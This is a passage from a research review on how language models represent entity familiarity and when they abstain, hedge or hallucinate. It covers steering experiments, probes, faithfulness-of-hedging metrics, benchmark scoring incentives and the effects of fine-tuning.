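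The features had much less effect when the researchers asked the model directly about its knowledge: "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature weakened that leaning for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature slightly strengthened it for unknown ones. A model can apparently decline to answer a question about someone and still claim to know who they are.

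### A separate feature for uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a second kind of feature, one that differs between right and wrong answers. They left out all abstentions and measured activations after the question but before the answer, at the marker that opens the model's turn. For each feature, they computed

*t* = (average activation for right answers − average activation for wrong answers) / standard error of the difference.

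A value of *t* far from zero means the feature's activations differ clearly between the two groups. As before, they chose the feature that worked most consistently across entity types.

In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about unknown or undisclosed things, such as the undetermined cause of a fire. It also raises the probability of words similar in meaning to "unknown" or "undisclosed".

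An AUROC of 0.73 is near the bottom of the range that the probes in *No Answer Needed* reached on factual questions. But those probes could use the whole hidden state, while this score comes from a single feature with a meaning people can recognise. The model answered all the questions in this test, so a feature linked to uncertainty can be active without leading to an abstention. The test covered only films, cities and songs, because the model abstained on almost every question about players.

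### Abstaining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the same behaviour in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt, then tested the connections by strengthening or weakening features. When they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. When they removed the chat format and gave it only the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport, the model finished it with "pickleball".

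In their explanation, the model abstains by default in a conversation. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Names also activate "unfamiliar name" features by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model says "basketball". Nothing suppresses them for Batkin, so the model abstains.

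Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty.

This account also explains one way a model can give a false answer about a name it half knows. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and these suppressed the features for abstaining even though the model couldn't produce a correct title. When the researchers weakened the known-answer features enough, the model abstained on Karpathy too.

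The evidence for this circuit comes from a handful of prompts, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model abstain when asked about Michael Jordan. Most of the interventions also needed activations far stronger than the prompts normally produce, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tried a similar experiment on the base version of that model. The post added 4,697 features active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin to the Batkin prompt. Adding them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. This is weak support for a recognition mechanism, because features active for Jordan naturally include some about basketball. Removing the same features from the Jordan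 prompt did about as much damage as removing 4,697 random ones. A base model also has no trained habit of abstaining, so the experiment couldn't test whether abstention is the default.

### Steering familiarity in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka's steering experiment used a more recent model and no SAE. The familiarity direction was the average hidden state for 42 famous Polish athletes minus the average for 84 obscure and invented ones, at layer 30 and scaled to length 1. Brzezinka then added a multiple of this direction at every position while the model answered "Who is X?":

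**h** → **h** + α × (‖**h**‖ / √3840) × **d**,

where 3,840 is the number of entries in each hidden state **h**. At α = −24, the added vector is about 39% as long as the hidden state, and at α = +8 it is about 13% as long. These pushes are smaller than the ones in Gemma 2, but they apply to every token instead of only a few.

Pushing towards "unfamiliar" with α = −24 raised abstentions on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" with α = +8 reduced abstentions on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model instead wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. The effect grew steadily with the size of the push. Sampling five answers per athlete instead of one gave almost the same results.

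As a control, Brzezinka steered with three random directions of the same length, which never produced an abstention. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, the random directions made every answer empty, repetitive, garbled or not in Polish, while none of the answers steered with the familiarity direction had these faults. So a large change to the hidden states isn't enough to explain the result. But garbled text can hardly count as an abstention, so the random directions had almost no chance of producing one at these strengths. A more informative control would be a direction that leaves the text coherent but is unrelated to familiarity, such as the difference between athletes and musicians.

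The experiment found a second direction, at layer 44, that separates unfamiliar athletes on whom the model abstained from those it answered about. This direction is clearly different from the first (cosine similarity −0.14). Pushing against it cut abstentions on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing along it added only 5 to 7 points and had no effect on famous athletes. This suggests that Gemma-4 represents familiarity in its middle layers and the decision to abstain in later ones, and that the decision depends partly on familiarity.

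Among the obscure and invented athletes, however, the natural level of familiarity in the middle layers barely predicted which ones the model would abstain on (AUROC of about 0.6), although steering still controlled abstention completely. Steering along a direction can therefore strongly change a model's behavior even where the direction's natural variation explains little of it.

### Does the model normally decide this way?

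Che and Li measured the activation of the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. It never rose above about 32 on ordinary questions about unknown entities, but steering the way Ferrando and colleagues did pushed it to about 118. An activation that high may have effects that no real name would produce.

They therefore set the feature to 15.5, near the top of its normal range, at the last token of the name. Abstentions rose from 37% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance. When they set the feature to 118 at the same token, abstentions rose to 49%.

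The next test used pairs of similar questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Across 148 pairs, Gemma abstained on 41 more of the unknown entities than of the known ones. Che and Li then copied the feature's value from one question in each pair to the other:

- **Installation** copies the value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question. If the feature is enough to cause abstention, the model should now abstain on the known entity about as often as on the unknown one.
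- **Removal** copies the value the other way. If the model depends on the feature, it should now abstain on the unknown entity less often.

Installation produced about 5 of the 41 extra abstentions (12%), and removal eliminated about 3 (7%). Neither effect is clearly different from zero.

A single feature may be too narrow, so they also tried the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown entities, much like Brzezinka's familiarity direction. In a third test, called rescue, they changed an earlier layer to make unknown entities look known. They then restored the direction to its original value at a later layer and measured how much of the effect this reversed. The table gives the share of the difference in abstention that each edit transferred, eliminated or reversed:

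| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The broader direction clearly matters more than either feature, but in opposite ways in the two models. In Llama, installing it is nearly enough to cause abstention, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it eliminates more than half of the extra abstentions, but installing it produces only about a quarter of them. To check the method, Che and Li ran the same tests on a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in a very small model. Installation and removal both scored about 0.95, so the tests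 can detect a mechanism that a model uses.

Different names for the same entity gave a similar result. Gemma answered questions about 500 entities 11 points more accurately when the questions used a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. So the hidden state at the name contains the information needed to answer, but this feature doesn't carry it. This also casts doubt on the feature's effect on attention, which Ferrando and colleagues showed only with strong steering.

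Che and Li's tests could underestimate the features' effect on refusals, since they changed only one token at one layer. They showed this limitation with a direction for refusing on instruction. Setting it to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and position lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from the whole model, so they may have caught effects that a single-token edit misses. But their method also removes anything else the model uses the direction for, so it doesn't settle how much the features affect refusals either.

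Brzezinka acknowledges the same gap in the Gemma-4 experiment, which steered every token of the answer and tested the direction on the same athletes used to derive it. Showing that Gemma-4 normally works this way would require steering only the prompt tokens, testing on new names, and keeping familiarity within its natural range.

### Other attempts to repeat the result

Two other studies from 2026 found that recognising unfamiliar entities is easier to reproduce than controlling abstention. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) found an entity-recognition feature in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, a far larger model than Gemma 2 2B. The feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe scored 0.89, but chance could explain the difference. According to Che and Li's summary of the steering results, changing this one feature did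 not improve the model's calibration, and removing several features made it hallucinate more.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between detecting fake entities and controlling refusals in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One direction in the hidden states identified fake entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely affected refusals and made fabrication worse. Another direction controlled refusals but detected fake entities poorly. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.20, so they were roughly 80 degrees apart. In one test, turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60%.

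This seems to conflict with Brzezinka's result, where a direction built from familiarity alone controlled abstention completely. The models, the layers and the contrasts that define the directions all differ. Brzezinka compared famous athletes with a mixture of obscure and invented ones. Gemma-4 also abstained much more often on the second group, so the familiarity direction may contain some of the difference between answering and abstaining. A direction that detects only whether an entity is fake may be detecting the spelling of the names, in which case we wouldn't expect it to control abstention.

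### When answering wins over abstaining

Even a model with a working signal of ignorance may answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how this happens in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model produces its first token, they compute

margin = score of the best token for starting an answer − score of the best token for starting an abstention.

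A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's full response 98% of the time. The margin was usually lower on questions with no available answer than on answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the questions with no available answer.

The researchers then split the margin into the contributions of each attention head and MLP. They found that a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total, strongly affects the decision. Components in earlier layers push towards answering. Those that push towards abstaining mostly act later, and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even multiplying their output by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers.

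This seems to contradict what the Anthropic researchers found in Claude, where abstention is the default and familiarity switches it off, but the two studies used different kinds of question. Instead of asking about unfamiliar names, Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the information needed. Such questions may well mention familiar entities, which in Claude would suppress the default and leave later layers to correct the mistake. The late components also fit with the direction Brzezinka found at layer 44 of Gemma-4. Running both kinds of question through one model would show whether they share a mechanism.

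### Do recall and confidence share components?

A model's confidence could come from separate machinery that checks whether a name is familiar, or from the process of recalling the answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu et al., 2025) tested these possibilities on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. It measured confidence with a probe trained on each model's last layer to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, as in P(IK).

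In one experiment, they blanked out the entity's name in questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and then restored the hidden state at one location at a time. If recall and confidence depend on the same parts of the model, restoring a location should bring both back by the same proportion. Here is an example of what this predicts (the numbers are made up):

| | Normal | Name blanked out | One location restored |
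|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probe's confidence | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Restoring this location brings each value halfway back. In most cases, the proportional rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the probability of the right answer across 100 questions per model.

They also switched off whole attention or MLP layers, one at a time. The layers that mattered most for accuracy also tended to matter most for the probe's confidence. The match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and data set, but the median share of variation explained was only 33%. Some of the overlap is trivial because switching off certain layers damages the model's language in general, which affects both accuracy and confidence.

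Teplica and colleagues conclude that confidence comes mainly from the recall process. Their results make it unlikely that the probe relies on a wholly separate check of the name. But the probe is an outside classifier that uses the model's final layer, so anything that disrupts recall earlier in the model is likely to affect it too. The experiments don't show that a model uses the same information when it hedges or abstains.

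The probe's confidence can also rise while the probability of the right answer falls. This happened when the researchers asked who owns Google Street View and restored the word "Google", which is also the right answer. They had to exclude from the restoration experiment any question on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, since there was no correct recall to trace. The excluded questions include those that a model gets confidently wrong. In some of these cases, the probe's confidence seemed to follow the path of the wrong answer, which fits Cheang and colleagues' view that hidden states reflect recall rather than truth.

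## Do models hedge where their knowledge is thin?

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer questions about the person without hedging. We don't need to understand the mechanism to measure how often this happens. We can compare the model's hedges and abstentions with an estimate of how much it knows about each entity.

### The test with four groups

Suppose a model answers five questions about each of 200 entities. An estimate such as KEEN's score sorts the entities into 100 that the model knows little about and 100 that it knows well. Each answer also either expresses doubt, through a hedge or an abstention, or expresses none. This gives four groups of answers (the numbers are made up):

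| | Hedges or abstains | Does neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Knows much | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The model shows unhedged ignorance in 350 of the 500 answers in the top row, or 70%. It hedges needlessly in 50 of the 500 answers in the bottom row, or 10%.

The rates of needless hedging and unhedged ignorance are each misleading alone, because a model can bring the first to zero by never hedging and the second to zero by always hedging. A better summary is the difference between the hedging rates in the two rows, which is 30% − 10% = 20 points here. This difference is zero for a model that always or never hedges, and zero on average for one that hedges at random.

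Errors in the estimate make a model look worse at hedging than it is. Suppose that one in five entities in each row belongs in the other. Some hedges counted as needless then concern entities the model knows little about, and some answers counted as ignorant concern entities it knows well. If the model hedges on the misplaced entities as often as on correctly placed entities of the same kind, its real hedging rates are about 37% and 3%, a difference of 33 points instead of the measured 20. This matters for KEEN because its scores correlate with accuracy at only about 0.6.

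The result also depends on where we draw the line between knowing little and knowing much. We can avoid drawing one by comparing the hedging rate with the model's estimated knowledge over the whole range of estimates.

### KEEN's scores and hedging

Gottesman and Geva calculated the share of questions about each entity on which Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B hedged, and compared it with the entity's score from the version of KEEN that uses vocabulary tokens. In both models, the score fell as the hedged share rose. They suggest that models may hedge based on the same internal features that KEEN uses.

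An answer counted as hedged if it contained any of twelve phrases, including "I'm not sure", "I don't know", "I'm sorry", "can anyone help me" and "clarify your question". The list didn't include "probably", "possibly" or "I think", so an answer such as "She was probably born in Leipzig" counted as unhedged. The experiment therefore mostly measured abstentions and requests for help or context.

The phrases are particularly hard to interpret for Pythia, which was not trained as an assistant and so never learned to abstain. "Can anyone help me" looks like the continuation of a web forum post. Pythia may produce such text when it has little information about a name. The text would then be a sign of ignorance, but it would not show that the model was expressing doubt.

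Testing hedging against KEEN's estimates also risks being circular, because KEEN is trained on accuracy scores that count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Gottesman and Geva don't describe removing hedged answers from these scores.

Suppose Vicuna could correctly answer 60% of questions about each of two singers, but abstained on half the questions about one of them, regardless of whether it knew the answers. Its measured accuracy would be 60% for one singer and about 30% for the other. A probe trained on these figures would learn to give lower scores to entities on which the model abstains more often, even if abstention had nothing to do with knowledge.

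The circularity is probably only partial. An answer such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was Ajaccio" counts as both hedged and correct. A question also counts as answered if the model succeeds on any of its variants, so abstaining on one variant need not lower the accuracy. The probe trained on questions also predicted how many of the claims in Vicuna's biographies were true, a measure that leaves out people on whom a model abstains. Still, we can't determine from the published result how strongly hedging follows knowledge, especially without a correlation coefficient.

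A cleaner test would measure knowledge and hedging separately. It could measure accuracy by requiring the model to guess, then count hedges in the model's answers to different questions about the same entities under an ordinary prompt. Comparing entities that are about equally popular would also help, since a model might hedge only because a name looks rare.

### Models that almost never abstain

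The Bielik models would do very badly on the four-group test, because they abstained only twice and hedged only once in 2,520 answers about athletes. Both abstentions came from the largest model, one on a question about an obscure athlete and the other on a question about an invented athlete.

Brzezinka had another language model read every answer because a search for six set phrases had failed. The search matched only a song title and missed both abstentions. Other phrase lists could make similar errors, though these matter less when a model abstains often.

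Brzezinka's second study counted abstentions with a list of phrases, so it may have missed a few, and it did not count milder hedges. Each model gave five answers about each of 240 real and 80 invented Polish entities:

| Model | Real entities it mostly got right | Abstentions, real entities | Abstentions, invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | about 51 of 240 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
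| PLLuM-12B | 25 of 240 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 of 240 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 13 of 240 | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

Qwen3 gave mostly wrong answers about 233 of the 240 real entities and never abstained. Gemma was right about only slightly more of them, but it abstained in 44% of its answers about real entities and 62% of its answers about invented ones.

Gemma's abstentions depend much more on the type of entity than on whether it exists. It abstained in 58% of answers about real athletes, 64% for writers and 52% for musicians, but only 3% for cities. Better knowledge of cities doesn't explain the low rate, because Gemma must have been mostly wrong about at least 44 of the 60 real cities. It answered about nearly all of them, but was mostly right about only 13 real entities of any type.

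Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to any effect of knowledge. A developer might well train a model to be more careful about people, since false claims about them can do more harm. Under the four-group test, though, the model's answers about most of the cities count as unhedged ignorance.

Within one type of entity, Gemma's abstentions follow familiarity to some extent. It abstained on seven of the 42 famous athletes, and these tended to have the least familiar activations. The measure of how widely activity is spread across neurons separated these seven from the other 35 with an AUROC of 0.96. Seven is a small number, but Brzezinka had chosen the layer using a different comparison, so the result doesn't come from picking the best of many layers. The same measure barely predicted abstention among obscure and invented athletes.

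Models abstain more readily when the question itself has no answer. Nguyen and colleagues' ten chat models all leaned towards abstaining on most such questions. The share they leaned towards answering ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. By contrast, three of Brzezinka's four models never abstained when asked about an invented person. A model may learn in training to abstain on some kinds of question without learning to abstain when a name is unfamiliar.

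### Does a hedge match the model's own confidence?

Entity-level estimates are too coarse to judge a single hedge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a test that works on individual answers. An answer is faithful if it sounds as confident as the model is. For a response containing *n* assertions,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |decisiveness(*A*) − confidence(*A*)|,

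where the sum runs over the assertions *A*.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, judging only by how the response puts it. Confidence comes from asking the model the same question again, 20 times in the experiments:

confidence(*A*) = 1 − share of new answers that contradict *A*.

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician, and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose also that the first claim has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1. If the second has a decisiveness of 0.5, but only 2 of 20 new answers contradict it, its confidence is 0.9. The faithfulness of the whole response is then 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The response loses points for hedging too much, just as it would for sounding certain about a claim that the model often contradicts.

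The score depends on how many easy questions a test contains, because a model that always sounds certain scores high on questions where it is confident. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence and average the bins with equal weight, which gives the conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain has a cMFG of 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the bins.

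They used Gemini Ultra to score the answers and tested five models. These are the results on PopQA:

| Prompt | Gemini Nano | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Asked to hedge when uncertain | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Same, with worked examples | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when repeated answers contradicted each other. When asked to hedge, they sometimes did, but often in the wrong places. Worked examples helped GPT-4 but eliminated Gemini Ultra's improvement. On Natural Questions, which are real questions from users, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.59.

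Even the cMFG of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model whose hedges carry no information could score higher. If a model hedged every answer equally, so that each one sounded 50% likely to be true, the average gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would be 0.25. Its cMFG would then be 0.75, higher than any result in the study. Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedges ignore its confidence, but only some such models would score 0.5. We also need to know whether decisiveness rises with confidence, and they found that the correlation was weak in two of the best combinations.

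The measure also leaves out abstentions, so a model gets no credit for abstaining when it should. Abstentions rose from 1% of answers with the ordinary prompt to 10% when the models were asked to hedge.

A faithful answer can still be false. If a model always says that Obama was born in Chicago, its confidence is 1, and saying so without a hedge is perfectly faithful. The four-group test complements the faithfulness test because it can catch such errors, especially when it estimates knowledge from correct and incorrect answers.

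### Later work on faithful hedging

*MetaFaith* (2025) compares more ways of asking a model to express doubt, such as asking it to do so as a human would. It also reports the rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which a model can't inflate by hedging everything equally. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the test to individual steps of a model's reasoning and averages only over the range of confidence the model uses. Other researchers try to teach models to hedge faithfully. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on faithfully hedged answers, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning.

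One objection to all of this is that a model might use hedges consistently but differently from people. Its "perhaps" could reliably mean 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used that hedge:

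internal confidence of a hedge = total confidence of the sentences containing it / number of such sentences.

They then checked whether these averages held for new questions. GPT-5's confidence in a sentence differed from the average for that sentence's hedge by 0.11 on questions from the same data set, and by 0.26 on questions from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference grew only from 0.08 to 0.12, but that model's hedges all stood for fairly similar levels of confidence, so there was less room for error.

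Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one data set to another, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. But Liu and Cohan had included having no hedge as one of the options. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge seems to be more informative than which hedge it contains. This suits the four-group test, which records only whether a hedge is present.

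### Is the model's confidence a good guide?

Faithful hedging is useful only to the extent that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, compared the two on 7,731 facts from Wikidata. For each fact, they gave a model several candidate statements, such as that the politician Balach Marri died in Afghanistan or in Iran, and measured its confidence as the relative probability it assigned to the most likely statement. Most models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 points for Gemma 3 12B and 9 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

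Kissling and colleagues reduced the gap to about 5 points for both models by averaging confidence over five phrasings of the statement, counting confidence as zero for any phrasing that changed the answer. A model that hedged according to its confidence under one phrasing would therefore tend to hedge too little. Confidence estimated by asking an identical question repeatedly may have the same weakness, because repetition doesn't show whether a new phrasing would change the answer.

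Newer models are still poor at stating their confidence. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.61, counting abstentions as wrong. A separate model trained to judge the answers reached 0.86. Removing every hedge from the answers changed the judging model's AUROC by less than 0.002, so it evidently relied on other clues. The questions ranged from short facts to mathematics and images, so these figures don't measure how well the models do on entities in particular.

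If a better confidence score is available, another program can add the hedges afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust a confidence score to match past accuracy, look up hedges that readers would associate with the adjusted score, and have a language model rewrite the answer using them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment. They also report better "faithfulness", by which they mean that the expressed confidence matches whether the answer is true, not how confident the model is.

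### Why guessing can pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model didn't hedge, even though the disagreement between its answers shows that it had no settled belief about the date.

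"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations to two stages of training. A model that learns to imitate text will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these questions, but the paper argues that the usual benchmarks discourage this.

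Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine work this way, and the tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for an abstention.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions from knowledge and get 54 of them right. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time (the numbers are made up):

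| | Abstains | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 58 |
| Wrong | 6 | 42 |
| Abstained | 40 | 0 |
| One point per right answer | 54 | 58 |
| Same, minus one point per wrong answer | 48 | 16 |

The guessing model ranks higher under the usual scoring even though it makes seven times as many errors. The difference would show if reports also gave accuracy on attempted questions, which is 90% for the model that abstains and 58% for the one that guesses. In their later paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues recommend tracking both kinds of accuracy, which summary scores such as the Omniscience Index combine.

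Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers and zero if it abstains. The first is greater exactly when *p* > *t*, so the best strategy is to follow the instructions. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% it should be 3 points, although the paper lists 2.

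This explains missing abstentions better than missing hedges. A grader that looks for the right name gives full credit to "I'm not sure, but I think it was Ajaccio", so a model loses nothing by hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another incentive that would explain both. Developers often train models with a reward based on human ratings, and people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

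### Bad incentives or a weak signal?

If scoring is the problem, rewarding abstention should help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled how often the models abstained when they might have answered correctly.

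Yona and colleagues suspect instead that models often can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. If so, better incentives would only change how many right answers models give up to avoid errors. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the model in their simulation had to give up about 28% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. That share fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95.

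Results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, fit this explanation. Most frontier models rarely abstained and made many errors, while those that made fewer errors abstained often and gave fewer right answers overall. No model combined few errors with many right answers. Yona and colleagues also cite research in which models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations, as we would expect if they can't tell when they are hallucinating.

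The two explanations seem to apply to different errors. Bielik's hidden states separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, so a weak signal can't be why the models write biographies of people who don't exist. They could abstain on invented names with little effect on their answers about famous ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with unanswerable questions, models also fail to use all the information in their activations. A small classifier chose whether to answer 12 points more accurately than the models did, using activations from the components behind that decision, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

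The signal is weaker for real entities that are only moderately well known. In Brzezinka's second study, the familiarity probe predicted wrong answers about real entities with an AUROC of 0.76 for Bielik-11B and 0.72 for PLLuM-12B. With a signal this weak, a model that abstained whenever familiarity was low would withhold many correct answers. The signal is even weaker for false associations with well-known people, which helps explain why training a model to decline them has worked poorly.

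Benchmark scoring can't be the whole explanation either. The developers of Gemma, Qwen, PLLuM and Bielik all work in a field that mostly rewards right answers, yet Gemma-4 abstains on more than half of the questions about people and the other three models abstain on none. The difference probably comes from how each developer trained its model to respond, since Gemma's abstentions change when steering alters familiarity. An experiment could separate the effect of scoring from that of knowledge by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, raising it in steps, and checking whether the new abstentions are mainly on questions about entities the model is estimated to know little about.

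## What does fine-tuning do to knowledge, and to what the model says it knows?

Developers usually shape how a model responds by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to turn it into an assistant or prepare it for one field. Fine-tuning can teach the model new facts, but it can also make it worse at recalling old ones or less likely to abstain when it should.

Gottesman and Geva used KEEN to track how fine-tuning changes what a model knows. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B separately for each of 20 entities, on paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page. Each run went through the paragraphs 100 times but changed less than 0.5% of the model's parameters. They then measured accuracy and KEEN's score for the target entity and 256 others, using the probe they had trained before this fine-tuning.

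On average, accuracy on the target rose by 16 points and KEEN's estimate by 18. The estimate evidently responds to training on the entity, but it may not be responding to the facts, because reading the same paragraphs 100 times also makes the name more familiar. Fine-tuning on paragraphs that leave out the answers to the test questions would test this, since the estimate should then rise only if it tracks familiarity.

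For the other entities, accuracy fell while KEEN's estimates stayed roughly constant.

### Are the lost facts still there?

Either the probe had failed to detect that the model had lost facts, or the facts were still in the hidden states and the model had stopped using them in its answers. To find out which, Gottesman and Geva took the model they had fine-tuned on paragraphs about the biochemist Adil Shamoo and picked 85 other entities on which its accuracy had dropped but KEEN's score had not. Average accuracy on these entities fell from 50% to 24%, while KEEN's average score went from 46% to 49%.

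They then used patching, which copies hidden states from one place in a model to another and lets the computation continue from there. Both of their tests take hidden states from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model while it processes a question:

- The first test copies the hidden states at the entity's name into layer 30 of the same model. The information about the entity skips the layers in between and arrives just before the output.
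- The second test copies the hidden states of all the tokens into layer 30 of the *original* model, which then finishes the answer.

The first test raised accuracy by 24 points and the second by 27, so each recovered nearly all the accuracy the model had lost. For Alexander the Great, accuracy had fallen from 60% to 36%, and both tests brought it back to 55%. Gottesman and Geva conclude that the facts are still represented in the middle of the fine-tuned model and that its later layers suppress them. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, fine-tuning caused recall failures but left encoding mostly intact.

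The recovery is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. A question counted as recovered if patching from any one of the four layers gave the right answer, so the patched model had four chances to the unpatched model's one. On the song "A Whole New World", the original model answered 40% of the questions correctly and the patched one 80%. Patching the original model in the same way, with four chances, would show how much of the gain comes from the method. We also can't use the 85 entities to estimate how common such failures are, because Gottesman and Geva selected them for the gap between accuracy and estimate.

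### Can a probe trained before fine-tuning be trusted afterwards?

For those 85 entities, KEEN seems to have tracked what the fine-tuned model still stored, but it overestimated the model's accuracy by 25 points. Using it to decide when the model should abstain would have let through many wrong answers.

A more basic worry is that fine-tuning changes the hidden states themselves, so that a direction which meant one thing before may mean another afterwards. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this for probes that detect harmful requests. He trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it, unchanged, to two models built from each base: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were all that mattered,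 and the two classes formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep this share of the separation between them:

share kept = cos(angle of rotation).

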